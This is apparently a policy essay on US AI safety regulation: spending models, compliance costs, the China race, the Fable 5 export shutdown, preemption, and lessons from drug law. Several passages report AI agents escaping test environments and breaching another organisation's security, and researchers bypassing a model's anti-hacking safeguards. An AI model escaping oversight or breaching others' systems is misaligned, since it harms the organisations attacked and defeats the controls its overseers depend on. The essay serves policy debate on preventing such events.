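Spending on AI safety won't remove all of the risk, so the right amount depends on how well it works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk is preventable, and spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove half of the preventable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if it places no value on future generations. That share falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large,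 and to 5.9% if only a fifth of it is preventable. It rises to 29.5% if society also counts one future generation the size of today's population.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

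For example, optimal spending in the model is zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly. Under the model, a society that trusted this forecast would spend nothing, while one that thought the risk was 2% would spend 23.2% of GDP every year. People who disagree about the risk will therefore still disagree about how much to spend after using the model.

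The model is also about spending, and a dollar of compliance costs might buy much less safety than a dollar of research. But its typical results are far larger than what Congress is considering. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times the funding for the testing centre in the June draft.

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks whether faster growth could justify a risk of extinction. In its example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how much people dislike risk and whether there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them. If rich people gain little from becoming richer, they shouldn't risk their lives for it. But Jones found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, because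 they would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

This choice between AI now and no AI at all favours taking risks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends the model to include pauses for safety research and growth from sources other than AI. In the extended model, that other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Most regulation would delay some uses of AI rather than prevent them permanently, so its cost is closer to a few years of the extra growth from AI than to all of it.

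### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly an economy should start using a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry can switch to the new technology at any time, but if a disaster then reveals that the technology is harmful, some industries can't switch back. It therefore makes sense to begin with the industries where the damage would be smallest and to expand as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

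In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what they produce with it. Under these assumptions, ten years without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 13%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%.

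If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because the model assumes that it does more damage when people misuse it. With higher growth, the loss from a short delay is also smaller relative to the large long-run benefits.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people have learned more. This result supports rules on where people use AI, like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, more directly than it supports rules on training AI.

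The recommendation to go slowly depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers what happens if they learn by using it. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially if people can reverse it, because it reveals problems sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this kind of learning might justify experiments in a few industries.

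Both assumptions fit some of the evidence. Hospitals discovered the faults in a sepsis prediction tool by using it, and they could stop using it. But internal tests showed OpenAI how its agents might escape before any customer had used the agents. Extinction also can't be reversed. Neither model includes a disclosure law, which could help by letting everyone learn from one company's tests without first adopting its product.

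### What compliance costs, and who pays

Writing a safety framework takes about the same work whether a company has ten customers or ten million. Suppose a large developer needs 25 people to comply with a disclosure law, and each costs $400,000 a year. The $10 million total would be 2% of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, 0.5% for Alder, and 0.1% for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

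A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised the threshold to $500 million. According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more companies because their compute thresholds are lower and officials can add smaller models they consider a systemic risk.

Even if six developers each spent $10 million, for a total of $60 million, the law would pass the test by lowering the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by six in 100,000. But counting only staff and lawyers can miss a larger cost, because a law that works also changes how companies operate. American mines, for instance, became safer but less productive after their owners had to report safety citations to investors. If a disclosure law led Alder to delay a release by a month to fix a fault, the delay could cost far more than the report.

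Audits and licences add other costs, because an auditor needs access to staff and computers and a licence applicant has to wait for an answer. If a product earns $100 million a month and a month's delay loses that revenue for good, the delay costs as much as ten years of the imaginary compliance team's salaries, but it costs very little if customers buy a month later. Companies know the most about these losses but have a reason to exaggerate them, so Congress should ask for the assumptions behind any figure a company provides.

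### Whether regulation would help China

The Trump administration opposes AI rules mainly because it thinks they would slow American companies in a race with China. Its AI Action Plan, from July 2025, calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and would limit federal AI funding for states whose rules the administration considers too heavy. But CSIS points out that the plan also calls on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and prevent people from stealing or misusing them.

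Regulation would give China the lead only if it slowed American developers more than Chinese ones, and by enough to use up the American lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and everyone would otherwise move at the same speed. A rule that slowed the Americans by 2% would set them back about a week a year, so their lead would last about 25 years. If the rule slowed them by 25%, they would lose three months a year and the lead would be gone in two years. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a serious argument against long pauses and slow licensing, but a weak one against requiring developers to publish documents that most of them already write.

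Some rules could protect the lead. If a rival can steal a model or train its own on the model's answers, the company that spent billions on the original gains less from being first. Chinese access reportedly worried American officials in June 2026. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that the administration restricted Anthropic's models partly because a group linked to China had used one of them. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Still, anyone who takes the race seriously has a reason to support security requirements, even if they slow developers down a little.

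Requiring companies to publish how their models work could also help China. SB 53 addresses most of this problem by letting companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security, but the redactions leave the public with less information.

### How the government restricted Claude Fable 5 without an AI law

Companies might not be free to release their models even if Congress does nothing, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Opponents of regulation often assume that they will be.

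On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

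Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Anthropic said the demonstration revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The administration blamed the company. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", and *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official on the company's "recklessness".

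Outsiders can't tell whether the government prevented an attack or shut down a useful service for no good reason. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and Hoefer warned soon afterwards that almost everything known about the dispute was secondhand, much of it from people with a stake in it.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim of authority over an AI model as novel. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving it, was not an export. Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in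 Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Officials negotiated these terms in private, so other developers still don't know what would get their models suspended.

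The order was much more disruptive for Anthropic than anything in SB 53. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise because Congress had given them no suitable powers, but doesn't say whether the order was justified. Without broader safety rules, the department may have to send more private orders like this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

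The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require public criteria and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a model. Officials would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The flaws would not have met that standard if Anthropic described them accurately. A president could still look for another power, but a company would have a clearer rule to cite in court.

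A law limited to disclosure would not have solved this problem. Anthropic says it had worked with the American and British governments to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and it had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The government had access to the model but no procedure designed for restricting it. If Congress required more reports without creating such a procedure, officials would learn of more dangers and might respond with more orders like this one.

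## Whether a disclosure law leads to stronger rules or blocks them

Congress could pass a disclosure law now and add a procedure for restricting dangerous models later. That plan makes sense only if the disclosure law doesn't make Congress much less likely to add the procedure.

### How a first law can help or hinder the next

A modest law can lead to a stronger one. The government hires people to receive the reports, and they learn how developers work and notice what the reports leave out. Companies hire compliance staff, which makes the next requirement cheaper to meet. Critics can also point to specific failures. Before July 2026, they could only predict that SB 53 would miss serious incidents, but afterwards they could name the definition that had excluded one.

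The same law can also block stronger rules. Legislators who have voted for an "AI safety law" can tell voters that they dealt with the problem. Companies arrange their work around the first standard and then lobby to keep it. A federal law can be a greater obstacle, because it can forbid states to pass stricter rules.

There is little sign so far that disclosure laws have satisfied the public. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier that year, when SB 53 was already in force. In that survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. But most of the people surveyed had probably never heard of SB 53, so it couldn't have done much to reassure them. A federal law that the president signed on television would be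 a better test of whether disclosure satisfies the public.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

The states' experience somewhat supports starting small. On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and even auditors. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which required much less. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

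The earlier disclosure laws probably helped Illinois pass a stronger one, because its legislators could copy most of the text and argue about the addition, compulsory outside audits. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement at first, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Illinois enacted its requirement a year after California's attempt.

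But the states have taken only one step toward stronger rules. The three laws still let developers choose their own level of safety, and CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed while bills close to existing industry practice have passed. This could mean that legislators are strengthening the rules slowly, or that they can pass only what the industry will accept.

In Utah, even a disclosure bill failed to pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53 that required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later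 unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so sponsoring the bill evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters.

A bill in Congress has since revived the most contentious part of SB 1047. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

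Legislators had kept the idea from 2024, but their bill would probably not have covered the attack that came just before it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test during the attack, and one of the models was unreleased.

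### What changed OpenAI's position

OpenAI's change of position is a sign that resistance to regulation can weaken. In March 2025 the company asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). By August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

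Accounts differ on how firmly OpenAI had opposed SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a law the company had fought. Chen dates the opposition to 2024, but the California bill in dispute that year was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented rules in its August 2025 letter to Newsom but did not mention SB 53 by name. The company clearly disliked separate state regulation, but the evidence that it formally opposed SB 53 is weaker than the headlines suggest.

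Part of the change came before the summer's incidents. In May 2026, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described a plan that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage states to pass similar laws until there were enough to form a national standard in practice. It had already endorsed the Illinois approach, including audits, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a frequent critic of the company. OpenAI took this position two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it. California's and New York's laws are a better explanation, because once they existed, OpenAI had a reason to want the other states to copy them.

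In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, but wanted states to stop there. He warned of "policy creep" and a patchwork of state rules if they added much else. He published this on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Thirty-eight days later, OpenAI asked California to add a requirement to the law that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. The company also asked for stronger protection against models that get around their developer's own controls. Both requests go beyond disclosure because they would require precautions. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory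 national safety rules.

The state laws seem to have changed what kind of regulation OpenAI would accept, and the incidents seem to have affected how much regulation the company requested. SB 53's reporting system contributed little to the second change because, according to the state, it did not cover the attack. But the law did give OpenAI a text to amend, which is easier than starting from nothing.

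Self-interest could explain much of this as well. OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring, so a legal duty would impose the same cost on its rivals. A company that expects investigations also has a reason to look cooperative. OpenAI made its request on 22 August, nine days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left legislators very little time to act. A better test of OpenAI's commitment will be whether it supports a specific amendment in 2027 that would put it at some disadvantage.

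### When a federal start becomes a ceiling

States can add to their own laws later, and one state's modest law doesn't stop another from passing a stronger one. A federal law with a preemption clause can prevent every state from doing either.

Trump has pressed for a single national rule since his return to office, but he can't cancel state laws alone. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the effort, and that it had stalled in the courts by June. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) concludes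 that preempting state laws will require a bipartisan deal in Congress.

The proposals in Congress have become steadily narrower.

| Proposal | What states would lose | For how long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most laws aimed specifically at AI | 10 years | Congress dropped it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | The sponsors split it into separate bills |
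| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | The sponsors' summary gives no end date | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Not stated | No bill text yet |

People disagreed about which state laws the June draft would have displaced. According to Saxena, Trahan's office named the three state frontier laws, California's training data law and parts of its law on labelling AI content. Bullock expected courts to go much further and block any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they develop their models. He relied on a 2012 case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The ban formally covered sales, but in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law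 could do.

A state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. By the same reasoning, a court might treat this apparent rule about use as a rule about development if a developer could comply only by retraining the model. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in this way.

The draft's three-year limit gave some protection against a permanent ceiling, because the federal transparency and audit rules would have expired with the freeze and Congress would have had to return to the subject or let both lapse. Bullock was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI would be more capable and the risks harder to deny. He feared that Congress would in practice leave a 2026 standard in place indefinitely, because it finds AI laws much harder to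 pass than states do.

The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it preserves general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for children, and states' decisions about their own purchases. A state could arguably still make developers secure their model weights or keep a working shutdown mechanism, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But if the clause has no end date, it could block further disclosure rules for much longer than three years. It is also unclear whether "new" duties include those in existing state laws. The word might suggest that existing laws would survive, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

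Trahan's November outline would make the federal law a minimum standard, letting states keep or pass more protective rules. This removes most of the danger that a weak first law will block a stronger one, but also most of what the industry wanted from the bargain. A company that already meets a strict federal standard gains almost nothing when that standard overrides a weaker state law, and it would still have to deal with 50 legislatures. That may be why Obernolte has not signed on.

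A floor can also be hard to apply. Suppose federal law requires a confidential report within 72 hours, while a state allows 15 days but publishes the report. A judge would probably have to decide which rule protects people more.

### The case for one national standard

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a change in how the developer trains it, people in Utah get the changed model too, although they can't vote for California's legislators. The White House made a similar point in its March 2026 legislative framework, which called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Lehane adds that states lack the classified information they would need to judge some national security risks. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argues that a patchwork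 of 50 state laws would help China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

These are good reasons for Congress to act, but only three states have catastrophic-risk laws so far. Those laws share a template, so a developer can satisfy all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. Differences between state laws would become a serious problem if one state required something that another forbade, or if 20 states each demanded a different test.

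Bullock's better argument for federal law is that states can't administer complicated technical rules. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write them. He expects that without such standards, auditors will go easy on the developers that pay them. He also says California has no realistic way to make xAI improve its cursory safety framework. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

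He accepts that the department might do this badly at first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been sceptical about AI safety concerns. But if another incident changed the administration's mind, officials would already have the legal powers and some trained staff, so they would not have to improvise as they did with Fable 5.

This is an argument for building a federal regulator now, even if its first job is only to read disclosures. It doesn't justify preemption, because Congress can fund an agency without stopping states from legislating. Some legislators, however, demand preemption in exchange for their votes. Bullock would accept a limited form, replacing the three state frontier laws with strong federal rules on the same subjects. But if the federal rules were no stronger than SB 53, the country would lose Illinois's audits and states' freedom to experiment, and gain only a federal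 office to receive the reports.

### Drug law, which grew, and supplement law, which stayed light

American drug regulation began with labels. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labelling and required medicine labels to list certain ingredients, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. A company could still sell a useless or poisonous medicine if the label was accurate. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not forbid false claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the seller intended to deceive.

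The Act did give federal scientists a role, and their office grew into the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1933 its officials assembled an exhibit of harmful products that they had no power to remove from sale, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. The exhibit became known as the American Chamber of Horrors. Enforcing a weak law is supposed to reveal its gaps in this way, but the bill to replace the Act was still stuck in Congress in 1937.

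In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. In June 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

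The next big step came in October 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, and by that summer his reform bill was in trouble. Then, in July, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by using the 1938 law to demand more evidence. Thalidomide's problem was safety rather than effectiveness, but the scandal gave reformers the votes for a rule they already wanted.

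Dietary supplements, by contrast, still don't need approval more than 30 years after the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. The law lets companies sell them as long as they follow rules on labelling and manufacturing. To remove a product for safety reasons, the FDA has to show that it is unsafe. In the late 1990s Metabolife, which sold a popular weight-loss product containing the stimulant ephedra, told the FDA that it had received no reports of serious harm. It later handed over more than 14,000 records of health complaints. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, and Congress did not make companies report serious injuries until 2006.

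Supplements had disasters too. In 1989 contaminated tryptophan, an amino acid people took to help them sleep, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. Five years later, Congress limited the FDA's power over supplements instead of increasing it. Manufacturers and shops had persuaded many of their customers that the government wanted to take away their vitamins. The industry then became much harder to regulate as it grew. In 2019 the FDA's commissioner said the number of products had risen from about 4,000 when the law passed to more than 50,000.

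The two laws also had different purposes. The 1906 Act gave the government its first real powers over medicines, while the 1994 Act was partly an attempt to restrain an agency that wanted to do more. The 1906 Act also left some room for states, and in 1912 the Supreme Court let Indiana require fuller labels on animal feed than federal law did.

A federal AI disclosure law would be more like the drug law if it created an agency with power to write rules and let states go further. It would be more like the supplement law if it barred stronger state rules and gave the agency little power to add requirements. The July FRONTIER Act has features of both. It would create a regulator and require audits, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify each emergency order, much as the FDA must prove that a supplement is dangerous.

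Public opinion on AI looks more favourable to regulators than opinion on vitamins did in 1994. This could change as more people rely on AI. Someone who uses an AI model every day for work or medical advice may resist a law that might take it away, as many vitamin users did.

### Whether stronger rules have to wait for a disaster

Both of the big steps in drug law followed a disaster, and the 1906 Act did not prevent the first disaster. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to deal with existential risk in stages. The country could still respond after the elixir killed about 100 people, but if the first AI disaster is irreversible, there will be no chance to pass a second law.

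The events of 2026 are somewhat more encouraging, because legislators responded to incidents that, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the June draft. When she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Houchin cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). But by early December, these incidents had led to bills but no binding federal rules for frontier developers.

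When the elixir deaths of 1937 and the thalidomide scandal of 1962 became news, reformers already had a bill before Congress, and members had spent years arguing about its details. Congress passed the stronger law about eight months after the elixir deaths and about three months after the thalidomide scandal reached the American public. Even if Congress begins with disclosure, the FRONTIER Act and its rivals could give it a bill to act on after an AI disaster. Three months would be remarkably quick for Congress, but an escaped agent could do a lot of damage in that time.
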